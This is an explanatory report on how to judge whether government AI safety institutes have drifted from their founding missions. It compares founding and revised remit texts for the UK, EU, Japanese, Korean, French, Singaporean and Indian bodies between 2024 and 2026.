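# How to tell whether a government AI safety body has changed its mission: indicators and the European and Asian record, 2024 to 2026

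## What is a government AI safety body, and what would count as mission drift?

A government AI safety body is a state institute, office or unit whose stated work includes testing advanced AI or studying and reducing its risks. Not all of them have "safety" in their names. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. A year later, they and others set up an international network. Slides from July 2026 by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) list ten members: the US, the UK, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan.

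Governments have since renamed some of these bodies, moved them between ministries or given them new tasks. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these changes altered what the bodies' staff do day to day, partly because they never shared a single purpose.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) provides the closest thing to a shared description. It groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government institutions with a clear focus on the safety of advanced AI. These institutes do research, help write standards and cooperate with one another, and all three activities involve evaluations. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, such as whether it would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The institutes had no regulatory powers and no general responsibility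 for AI policy.

Even the three institutes fit the pattern only loosely. In 2024 only the UK had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. The US had detailed plans, and Japan expected to rely on tests that others developed. Araujo and colleagues also saw a possible second wave of institutes that would be more interested in innovation and the benefits of AI. They thought France might start it and that it might appeal to countries such as India. If they were right, a later body that talks a lot about growth may have had that focus from the start.

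### Seven bodies

| Body | Founded | Host | Legal form | Powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute) | November 2023 | Cabinet Office; in 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Part of a government department | None to regulate |
| EU AI Office | Decision of 24 January 2024, in force 21 February 2024 | European Commission, directorate-general for digital policy | Part of the directorate-general | Can evaluate models, request information and corrective measures, and apply sanctions |
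| France: INESIA | 31 January 2025 | The state's defence and security secretariat and its enterprise directorate, jointly | Grouping of four existing bodies, with no new legal entity | None of its own |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | 14 February 2024 | Secretariat inside IPA, a government technology agency | "Virtual organization" spanning 12 ministries and agencies and 5 related organisations | None to regulate |
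| Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | ETRI, a state electronics research institute | Affiliate of ETRI, with a basis in statute since January 2026 | None to regulate |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024, by designation | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | Existing research centre with a new role | None to regulate |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Hub with research institutions as its spokes | None announced |

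The UK government's page for the AI Security Institute lists it under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Araujo and colleagues found it in the science and technology department in 2024, so it has since moved.

The EU AI Office differs from the other bodies in that it enforces rules for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. These models can do many kinds of task, and include those behind major chatbots. The Office is still not an independent agency. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) made it part of an existing directorate-general and subject to that directorate-general's annual management plan.

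France's INESIA is a lighter arrangement that links the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the digital regulation unit PEReN and the national testing laboratory LNE. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes its mission as bringing together existing specialists.

South Korea opened its institute on 27 November 2024 with eight staff on loan from ETRI. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Parliament passed an act providing for an AI safety institute in December 2024, after the institute had opened, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The legal basis may be thin. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*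 (2025), ITIF, a Washington think tank, urged Seoul to amend Article 12 of the act so that the institute could test AI systems already in use and publish its findings.

Less public information is available about Singapore and India. Singapore's media and technology regulator designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre dating from 2022, as the country's AI safety institute. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the centre had really become one. The Japanese slides do not list India's institute among the network's ten members, although India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

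### Research institutes, secretariats and regulators

The seven bodies do three different jobs. The British, Korean and Singaporean bodies are research institutes, which employ people to test models and study risks. The French and Japanese bodies are coordinating secretariats, which get other organisations to do the work and combine their results. The Indian body is also a secretariat, at least on paper. The EU AI Office is the only regulator of the seven, and it applies law to companies.

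The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) compares some of these designs. It describes the UK as putting policy and technical decisions inside one ministry, and the Commission as running both the law and the promotion of AI from a single team. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and the ministries send policies and directives to an institute that investigates, examines standards and works out methods. The report acknowledges that Japan's participating organisations have different rules for handling information, and that the layers of governance make it hard to act quickly.

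These differences matter because an indicator, a publicly observable fact that is more likely if a mission has changed than if it has not, can mean different things in London and Tokyo. If a research institute loses half its testers, it will almost certainly run fewer tests. A secretariat could lose half its staff while the laboratories it coordinates carry on as before, so an observer of INESIA also has to look at ANSSI, Inria, PEReN and LNE. If a research institute stops publishing, there is reason to suspect a change, but a regulator may be quiet because it is conducting a confidential investigation. An absence of fines is informative only if the body has the power to impose them.

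A body can also fit more than one type. The EU AI Office regulates, but it also tests models and funds industry. Japan's institute released its own open-source evaluation tool in September 2025 and plans to build up its in-house capacity to evaluate models, which would make it more of a research institute. A change of type is worth recording, but it can move a body either closer to its founding purpose or further from it.

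### What drift is

Mission drift is a lasting change in what a body actually works on, away from the purpose it was founded for, whether or not anyone formally changed its remit (the tasks, powers and limits that an official document gives it). A temporary shift during a busy summit season does not count, and speeches alone cannot show whether a body has drifted. The hardest part is judging whether work has moved away from the founding purpose, since founding purposes are often broad enough to cover nearly anything.

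Political scientists and sociologists studied mission drift long before AI. In "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials learn to follow a rule because it serves some end, and in time come to treat following the rule as the end. He called this the displacement of goals. An AI safety institute would show the same displacement if it judged itself by the number of guides it issued or models it tested and no longer checked whether any developer changed anything as a result. This is hard to spot from outside because the institute keeps producing work.

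An agency can drift from its mission without a formal change of mandate, as Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained in articles of 1987 and 1989. After a coalition of politicians passes a law, the agency carrying it out may choose a policy somewhat different from the one they agreed on. To correct it, the politicians would have to agree again, and any of them who prefers the new policy can block the correction. This is called bureaucratic drift. McCubbins and colleagues argued that legislators anticipate it and write procedures into the law to hold the agency to the original bargain.

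The theory fits the EU AI Office fairly well, since changing the office's legal tasks requires agreement between the EU's institutions. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and the institutions reached a political agreement only in May 2026. The theory fits the British institute badly, because the institute sits inside a ministry and a minister can instruct it to change what it does. The institute is more likely to undergo what Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle, in a 1989 reply to McCubbins and colleagues, called coalitional drift, in which the politicians in charge change and the new ones want something else. A mission can drift without a new mandate, because staff can change their work while the remit stays the same. A new mandate doesn't prove drift either, since ministers may be rewriting the remit to match what staff already do.

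Adaptation to new risks is harder to classify. In the *American Political Science Review* in 2004, Jacob Hacker used "drift" to mean almost the opposite of a change of mission. He described American social programmes that stayed formally much the same while the risks families faced changed, so the programmes protected people less and less. An AI safety body could fail in the same way. If it runs the tests of 2023 on the systems of 2026, comparisons with its founding year will show no change, even though it is doing its job worse. This is not mission drift as defined here, because the work has not changed, but anyone who treats "no change" as good news will miss the problem. New work can also serve an old purpose. Japan's institute stated in 2024 that it would set its scope flexibly in response to global trends, and a turn to AI agents or robots falls easily within that. The test is whether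 the new work serves the founding purpose under new conditions or replaces it.

Capture by industry is one of several causes of drift. The classic case study is Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal development agency, won local acceptance by bringing established farm interests into its decisions, and those interests then skewed its agricultural and land policies. Selznick called this process co-optation. AI safety bodies run a similar risk because they depend on companies for access to models. Araujo and colleagues describe the relationship as productively close but note the worry that it could compromise the institutes' impartiality. Closeness alone is weak evidence of drift, however. South Korea's institute, for example, began with a consortium of 24 companies and institutions around it, so industry was involved from the start. Capture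 also may not show up as drift, since a captured institute could keep testing for the risks it was founded to test for but soften its conclusions.

A body that does too little of its job is weak, but it has drifted only if it has moved on to a different job. To tell which has happened, it helps to separate the total amount of work from how staff divide it. Suppose an institute has 50 staff, 40 of them testing models, and cuts reduce it to 20 staff, 16 of them testers. It has lost 60 per cent of its testers, but testing is still 80 per cent of its work, so it is weaker and has not drifted. Now suppose the institute instead grows to 100 staff and keeps its 40 testers. Testing falls from 80 to 40 per cent of its work, and if the new posts serve some other purpose, the institute as a whole has drifted. Outsiders can easily mistake the first case for drift and overlook drift in the second, because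 cuts make news and growth sounds like commitment. The Korean institute had eight staff at launch, against a planned 30 or so, which was evidence only of weakness.

### Three directions of change

A body's mission can narrow to cover fewer kinds of risk. It might drop societal harms (bias, manipulation, misinformation and damage to users' wellbeing) or loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. The mission can also shift toward security (here meaning crime, cyberattack, weapons and national defence) or toward competitiveness (AI adoption, domestic industry, investment and exports).

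A safety body can move toward competitiveness without formally narrowing its scope or shifting toward security, though commentary tends to treat the three changes as one. Japan's AI safety institute is a small example. In June 2024 its secretariat had five teams, for strategy, technology, frameworks, standards and security. By March 2026 it had a sixth, the Utilization Team, which planned a working group where more than 30 organisations try out safety assessment in areas such as robotics and healthcare. Part of the group's purpose is to promote the use of AI. This is a modest step toward competitiveness, since the institute's founding aims already included promoting innovation. The institute listed the same five areas of concern (social impact, governance, AI systems, content and data) in 2024 and in 2026, so its scope did not formally narrow. Nor did it shift toward security, which had its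 own team from the start.

By July 2026, the organisation chart of Japan's institute had only three teams, covering strategy, evaluation and research, and security. The Utilization Team was gone, though the working group remained. It would therefore have been premature to conclude in March that the institute was turning into an adoption agency.

### Why a baseline comes first

Measuring mission drift requires a dated baseline. For a government AI safety body, this is its founding text, first budget, first staff count and first year of publications. Without a baseline, observers tend to compare the body with what they assume it was for.

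The EU AI Office has had an economic aim since it was founded. Article 2 of the European Commission's founding decision told it to "contribute to the competitiveness and the economic growth of the Union". The 2026 version of the Commission's *European AI Office* page also mentions enhancing the EU's competitiveness and economic growth, and only one of the six units it lists is called "AI Safety". A reader who thinks of the office as a safety regulator might wrongly take this as a sign that industrial policy has taken it over. The balance between the economic aim and enforcement could still have shifted, but only staff or spending figures for each unit over time would show that.

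The same caution applies to two other bodies. Korea AISI's mission statement, *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*, includes helping Korean AI companies compete and expand abroad, and the director promised the same on opening day. In France, LNE (2025) described INESIA at its launch as dedicated to national security in AI and to public trust. If INESIA works on security problems in 2026, it is following its original mission.

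Whether a body's mission appears to have changed can depend on the baseline date. The British institute grew out of a Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 to help the UK "build and adopt" safe AI. The taskforce was renamed that September and became the AI Safety Institute in November. Adoption was among its goals in April, but by November it had turned to safety, so any later interest in adoption looks like a departure from a November baseline, but not from an April one. November is the better baseline because the government gave the institute its present form and a purpose of its own that month. April is also a reasonable choice, but anyone who uses it should say so before drawing conclusions.

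Staff counts are comparable only if they follow the same counting rules. The Japanese status report of March 2026 gives the EU AI Office about 60 staff, while the Commission's own page gives more than 125. An observer who took the first figure as a baseline and the second as an update would report that the office had doubled, but the two counts may cover different groups of people.

### Why costly signals outweigh cheap ones

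A costly signal is evidence, such as spending, staff posts or legal action, that is expensive to produce or reverse. The idea comes from economics, where Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) showed that employers can learn something about a worker from a qualification even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that less able workers find it harder to obtain. James Fearon (1997) later divided governments' costly signals into two kinds. A government can sink costs by spending money it will not get back, or tie its hands by making a later retreat expensive. Budgets and hiring are mostly sunk costs. A statute ties a government's hands, so Article 12 of the Korean act is stronger evidence of commitment than any mission statement.

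The gap can be put in numbers. The strength of a piece of evidence E is the ratio

P(E | the mission has changed) ÷ P(E | the mission has not changed).

An indicator is any fact that is more common at bodies whose mission has shifted than at bodies whose mission has not. Suppose, using invented figures, that ministers talk about "security" at 90 per cent of the bodies that have shifted toward it and at 60 per cent of those that have not, a ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that 30 per cent of shifted bodies move a quarter of their staff into a crime unit, compared with 2 per cent of unshifted bodies, a ratio of 15. An observer who starts with a 20 per cent estimate of a shift should raise it to about 27 per cent after hearing ministers talk about security, or to about 79 per cent after seeing the staff move. If the staff do not move, the estimate should fall only to about 15 per cent, because most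 shifted bodies do not move staff either.

A new name is among the weakest signs of a changed mission, because names are easy to change. In December 2025 the international network dropped "safety" from its title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Two months later its members published a joint document on how to evaluate AI. When the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, DIGIT reported that the technology secretary insisted its work "won't change", but the ministerial statement to the UK Parliament announced a new criminal misuse team. That team is much better evidence about the institute's mission than the new name or the technology secretary's assurance.

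Spending more on a safety body doesn't show which direction it is taking. Japan's cabinet decided in December 2025 to roughly double the staff of its AI safety institute, which still had only about 30 people the following March. The expansion is only a promise until the new staff arrive. Once they do, the expense will show that the government takes the institute seriously, but an observer will need to know what they work on to tell where the institute is heading. Budgets also change slowly. A minister can redirect a body in an afternoon, but its budget may take a year to reflect the change, and until then observers have only evidence that is easy to produce.

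## What do founding and revised remit documents show?

When a government changes what it wants from an AI safety body, the remit documents often change before the budget or staff do. Anyone can read these documents, and they show exactly which tasks were added or removed. But they are easy to write, so they are limited evidence that the body's work has changed. The best way to use them is to compare the old and new texts clause by clause, in five steps.

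1. Find the instrument that creates the remit. A body may have an act of parliament, a government decision, a press release and an "About" page, and these may not agree.
2. Rank the texts by how hard they are to change. A statute needs a vote in the legislature, and a government decision needs formal adoption. A minister can make a new statement in a day, and staff can edit a web page in minutes. The texts at the top of the ranking are the best guide to what a body must do. Those at the bottom may be a better guide to what ministers want this month.
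3. Align the texts, so that each task in the old one sits beside its nearest equivalent in the new one.
4. Mark each task as kept, removed, added, reordered or reworded. A task counts as removed only if the new text excludes it or omits it from a complete list. If it is missing from a list of examples, that proves very little.
5. Ask whether another body took over each removed task. If one did, the safety body has narrowed but the government still does the work.

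Secondhand summaries are a poor substitute for the remit documents themselves. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, dates the British renaming to January 2025 and attributes it to a broader mandate covering both safety and security. But ministers announced the new name in February, and the institute's scope had included both safety and security since 2023.

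### The British founding text

The British institute was founded without a statute and did not gain one when it was renamed, so a minister can replace any text in the British comparison without a vote. The Labour government had planned an AI bill that would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, eWeek reported. Parliamentarians asked about statutory powers for the AI Security Institute in July 2025 and about binding regulatory functions for it in October. Both times, ministers replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

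The baseline is *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a UK government paper that the science and technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented to Parliament. Officials updated the web copy in January 2024, so the print edition of November 2023 is safer to use.

Donelan gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI progressed quickly or in ways that nobody had foreseen. It had three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. Its early evaluations would probably cover four areas:

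- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether AI helps people commit cybercrime, run disinformation campaigns or acquire weapons, including through biology and chemistry.
- **Societal impacts:** psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, effects on democracy, and systemic discrimination.
- **System safety and security:** how well safeguards hold up against people trying to break them.
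- **Loss of control:** whether AI systems can deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

Other texts from the time confirm that bias was included deliberately. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a press release from the launch on 2 November 2023, promised work on risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the Bletchley summit, told a House of Commons committee that the government very much saw bias and discrimination as "dimensions of safety".

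The founding paper also defined "AI safety" broadly, as preventing physical, psychological, social or economic harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. It defined "AI security" much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) repeated that both were in scope.

When the institute was founded, it did not inherit two tasks from its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce: looking for new uses of AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities. Donelan kept both in the science department as policy functions. The transfer is clear on paper because the tasks and their new owner are named.

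### The renaming of February 2025

Donelan's Labour successor, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Three texts record what changed. The first is the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The other two, both from 24 February, are a written statement to Parliament on the AI Security Institute and a letter from Kyle (2025) to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee.

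| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Part of the societal impacts area | "Will not focus on" bias (press release and letter); "doesn't centre on" it (statement) | Removed |
| Freedom of speech | Not mentioned | Excluded alongside bias | Nothing to remove |
| Psychological harm, privacy, manipulation | Part of the societal impacts area | Not mentioned | Unclear |
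| Weapons and cyberattack | Part of the dual-use area | Leading examples of the institute's focus | Kept and moved up |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named, though cybercrime was | New criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office | Added |
| Loss of control | One of the four areas | Missing from the press release; in the statement and letter as risks from "the models themselves" | Kept |
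| Which models to test | Open and closed | Open and closed, "wherever they come from" | Reworded |
| Defence and security partners | A general promise to use their expertise | Named partners, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory | Made specific |

The 2025 texts are not quite consistent about bias. In the letter, Kyle used the phrase "will not focus", which means that an existing focus will end. In the statement, issued the same day, he used "doesn't centre on", which implies that bias was already not central. Someone who read only the statement could conclude that the institute had lost nothing. The letter is the better guide because its explicit exclusion is harder to explain away than a remark about what is central.

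An observer can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a subject was removed when it was not, as the example of loss of control shows. The press release of 14 February gave weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of serious risks and left out AI systems escaping human control. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that some risks might come from the models themselves and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them.

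The meaning of "security" also changed. Under the 2023 definition, an AI security institute would protect AI systems from hackers. Kyle used the word for protecting people and the country from those who misuse AI, which the founding paper had counted as part of safety. Security in Kyle's sense was therefore already in the institute's remit. The renamed institute kept most of that remit, put crime and national security first, and dropped part of the rest.

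The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, released on 6 May according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), sets out six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. It restores manipulation, which the February texts had left out, under human influence. Societal resilience covers risks that emerge as AI spreads through the economy and society. None of the six definitions names bias, discrimination or privacy. On paper, the institute dropped some societal harms and kept others. Judging how much it did about the ones it kept requires looking at its research after 2025.

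The mission sentence also changed, which drew much less comment. The AI Security Institute's mission is now to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it kept this wording when it moved to the Cabinet Office in 2026. The sentence no longer mentions "humanity" or minimising surprise. In 2023 the government wanted the institute to share information with civil society and the broader public, and suggested that it might help set up a way for the public to report harms. The three main routes to impact in the 2025 agenda are informing governments, shaping international protocols and advising AI developers. The institute still publishes research and free testing tools, so this is a change of emphasis, but its main audience is now officials and companies.

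Web pages should be read more cautiously than any of these texts. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute was listing seven research areas on its "About" page, including safeguards, alignment and control. The list included neither criminal misuse, the most prominent addition of 2025, nor chemical and biological risk. The page presents the seven areas only as examples, so these omissions don't show that the institute had abandoned either subject.

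### Was it true that the work "won't change"?

Kyle promised in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". The founding text contradicts this in one respect, since bias was in scope in 2023 but not in 2025. In the statement, he added that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The best test of that claim is the institute's own early work.

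In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) described four lines of work: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. It had already run two sets of bias tests. In the first, researchers repeated an earlier study of image generators with newer models and found that the stereotyped pictures persisted. In the second, they invented profiles of teenagers, varied only the sex or the parents' occupations, and asked a language model for career advice. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time when told that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents. When the parents were less affluent, the figure fell to 13 per cent and the model usually recommended becoming a historian. The institute was already measuring class bias in AI and publishing the results, which is hard to reconcile with the word "always".

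A fair amount of evidence still supports Kyle's position. At the end of its report on the bias tests, the institute announced a particular focus on psychological effects and effects on what people believe, so it seems to have been moving on from bias a year before any minister told it to. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since its founding, said in 2025 that its focus had been on security from the start. Bias was also never a large part of the written remit, accounting for two of the six examples in one of the four areas. If the four areas had received equal effort, and so had the examples within each area, bias and discrimination would have taken up a twelfth of the evaluations, about 8 per cent. The founding paper assigns no such weights, so the figure only illustrates how small the removed part could have been.

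The institute's work therefore stayed mostly the same, as claimed, but its remit changed. Ministers narrowed its scope in one area and shifted it toward security with a new team. The texts do not support the further charge that the institute turned toward competitiveness. The press release has growth in its title and announces a deal with the AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services, but a separate Sovereign AI unit made that deal. The founding paper already included the hope that safety work would lead to more adoption of AI.

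### The critics and the government's reply

Critics of the renaming raised different objections. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias from the renamed institute's scope. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move a downgrade of ethical considerations. He worried that if the government stopped asking what data goes into AI models, it would leave the largest internet platforms to decide. The founding paper partly supports his concern, because it had suggested that the institute might build tools to analyse training data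 for bias.

Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, was concerned about the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and did not mention bias. She took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of advanced AI in defence, and she feared that superficial checks would clear such systems before they were ready. In her view, evaluation has to be independent of partnerships with industry.

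The texts support Birtwistle's claims more than Khlaaf's. Birtwistle was right that the exclusion was explicit. The defence connection, by contrast, was in the founding paper, and Kyle described the laboratory's part as helping to assess what advanced AI can do in dual-use science. None of the three texts gives the institute a role in approving military systems. Khlaaf may still prove right about where the partnership leads, but the evidence would have to come from what the partners do.

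The government responded to the complaint about bias by saying that other people were handling it. Kyle named two programmes in the science department. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and the work on AI assurance is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

This answer is incomplete. Both programmes existed before the institute gave anything up, so their existence doesn't show that either took over its work. The department opened the Fairness Innovation Challenge in October 2023, and the founding paper refers to the department's assurance work. The government evidently thought in 2023 that bias testing at the institute would be useful alongside these programmes. The institute also had privileged access to the most advanced models, sometimes before release, which the programmes lacked. The government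 can fairly say that it still works on bias in AI, but neither the letter nor the statement assigns anyone to take over the institute's job of testing those models for bias.

### The EU: more powers, and a few exceptions

The EU AI Office has some of the highest-ranked texts. The European Commission created the office by formal decision in January 2024, before the AI Act was law, and noted that it might revise the decision once the Act was adopted. The decision includes the aims of uptake and competitiveness, and lists 15 tasks for implementing the Act, including developing methods to evaluate general-purpose AI models, monitoring for unforeseen risks, investigating possible breaches of the rules and helping to draw up codes of practice.

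The AI Act of 2024 wrote these tasks into law. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64* describes the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission, and every reference to the office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The law therefore protects the tasks but not the organisation, so the Commission could move the work to a different team and still comply.

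In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a drive to simplify its digital rules. Article 75, on supervising AI systems, changed the most. The original wording, available in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, gave the AI Office powers to "monitor and supervise" an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The new wording makes the office "exclusively competent" for supervision and enforcement. It also covers systems whose model was developed by another company in the same group, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

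The additions also require companies under the office's supervision to report serious incidents with high-risk systems to it. The office becomes responsible for checking some of those systems before they go on sale, although the Commission will delegate the tests to outside bodies. National authorities can ask it to investigate a suspected breach, and it has four months to tell them whether it will act. New articles let it inspect business premises, make companies' commitments binding and impose fines. It may also run a sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies try out new AI systems under supervision, with priority for smaller firms. Another clause entitles the office to "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, but sets no amount.

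The amendment to Article 75 also removed some AI systems from the office's remit. The old article had no exceptions. The new one excludes, among others, AI systems related to products already covered by certain EU safety laws, systems for critical infrastructure, and systems for the administration of justice. For example, the 2024 text provided for the AI Office to supervise an electricity grid safety system that a company built on its own general-purpose model, but the amended text leaves this to a national authority. The legislators explained that responsibility should stay with national authorities where specialised supervision exists. The amendment therefore specifies who is responsible for the excluded systems, whereas Britain named no body to take over the work on bias it removed.

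The European Commission's *Article 75*, an online version of the amended text, labels each passage as new or amended. Few governments do this much to help observers track changes. But the page does not show the old wording beside the new, so readers have to look up the 2024 text to see that the exceptions, labelled only "amended", remove systems from the office's remit.

On balance, the EU added tasks, mostly concerning enforcement, despite the regulation's "simplification" label. The regulation also relaxed some duties on companies, such as the obligation to ensure that staff understand AI. A clause-by-clause comparison should separate changes to a regulator's remit from changes to the rules it enforces, because the same law can expand a regulator's powers while relaxing those rules.

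### Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and India

Japan changed the law around its AI safety institute but left the institute's own tasks largely unchanged. The ministries involved set up the institute in February 2024 by agreement among themselves. In May 2025, parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required a national AI plan. The Act did not establish the institute or list its tasks, so the institute's remit still rests on a government decision. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025, aiming to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and also to expand the safety institute. Between 2024 and 2026, the institute kept all five of its areas of concern and added plans to evaluate models itself. The change is mainly in framing, because the same safety work now serves a national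 plan whose first aim is adoption. That could affect later choices about what to test.

South Korea moved its institute up the ranking by giving what had been a government initiative a basis in statute. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, as parliament passed it in December 2024, lists the institute's tasks: analysing risks, studying safety policy, developing evaluation methods and technical standards, cooperating with other countries, and supporting the Act's safety requirements for advanced AI. The statute added these formal duties without removing anything, and it does not task the institute with helping Korean companies compete. That aim appears only in the institute's mission statement and its director's remarks, which are at the bottom of the ranking because they are much easier to change.

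Under Article 12, the science minister "may" operate an institute, so a minister who closed it would not obviously break the law. A permissive clause binds a government less than a mandatory one, so observers should check the verb before counting a statute as a commitment.

In May 2024, Singapore's government announced a second role for the Digital Trust Centre, adding work on testing, safe model design, checking the origin of content, and governance to its earlier research on trust technologies. No later text appears to have removed or reworded these tasks, but an announcement is so easy to supersede that the fact that it still stands is weak evidence of what the centre does.

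France founded INESIA on 31 January 2025, two weeks before the British renaming, and gave it three tasks: analysing systemic risks to national security, supporting AI regulation, and evaluating the performance and reliability of models. The founding text already listed national security first, so France did not need to change its language. No task appears to have been dropped since. But each member body keeps its own remit, so a change to the cybersecurity agency's orders could alter INESIA's work without a change to the founding text.

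India's documents are the least detailed. The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 gave the institute a supporting role providing technical advice. The original announcement was so general that it could cover almost any later task, including this apparent addition.

### The international network drops "safety"

Like the British institute, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name. Ten governments launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the network replaced "Safety" in its name with "Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* called this a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities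 and the pace of AI development. The UK also became the network's coordinator.

The network's name now describes a method rather than a purpose. Measurement can serve adoption just as well as safety, and the network now argues for it on both grounds. In an account of a later meeting in Seoul, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* presents good evaluation as a condition of both trust in AI and its adoption. Still, the network has the same ten members, and testing was part of their cooperation from the start. The evidence suggests that the network has reframed what it does, and perhaps narrowed it somewhat toward the technical work on which all ten can agree.

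The network's new name did not change any member's remit. The network cannot give orders to its members, so its texts are weaker evidence than even a ministerial statement of what the Japanese or French body must do. Treating the renaming as evidence that all ten bodies had abandoned safety would count one weak signal ten times.

### What the texts cannot show

Remit documents do not show how a body divides its effort. The British founding paper listed four areas of evaluation side by side, and the institute could have complied by assigning 40 people to one and two to another. If ministers had never mentioned bias in 2025, the institute could have ended its bias tests without contradicting its remit. Its founding paper let it adjust its activities within the overall mission, and its later research agenda says the list of risk domains may change.

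Some of the relevant text is also secret. The institute withholds details of its testing methods so that nobody can game the tests, and the research agenda omits its work on dual-use science. That work is probably among the most important it does, but an outsider comparing public documents could not tell if it changed.

The documents also don't show when a change happened. In February 2025, Kyle announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias, but it had been turning toward other societal questions since at least February 2024.

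Formal powers are also limited evidence of what a body does. The amended AI Act lets the EU AI Office enter a company's premises, copy its records and seal its offices during an inspection. Article 75a sets out the procedure in detail, but it cannot show whether the office has enough inspectors to carry out inspections or whether anyone in the Commission wants them carried out.

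## What does ministerial direction show?

Ministers can change what a body does without amending its remit. The British institute's remit covers more than its staff could do at once, so whoever sets its priorities has a good deal of power over its mission. Ministers set these priorities through speeches, letters, national strategies and reorganisations.

Ministerial direction is evidence of what ministers want. It is evidence of a changed mission only if the body then acts differently and probably would not have done so anyway.

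### Which instructions bind?

How far a minister can bind a body depends mostly on who employs its staff. The British institute's staff are civil servants, who must carry out ministers' lawful decisions, even spoken ones. Singapore's digital minister has no such authority over the university researchers who make up that country's institute. The EU AI Office falls between the two, because its staff work for the European Commission and follow its leadership, but the AI Act gives them duties that no commissioner can waive.

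| Channel | What it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Nobody in law, though officials in the minister's own department usually treat it as a decision | Dates, money and staff |
| Commissioning letter or direct instruction | Officials who work for the minister | Whether companies will cooperate |
| National strategy | Ministries, if the cabinet adopts it | Usually the budget |
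| New parent department | Nobody directly; it changes which minister can give orders | What the orders will be |
| New reporting line | The head of the body, who must answer to someone new | Whether that person takes an interest |

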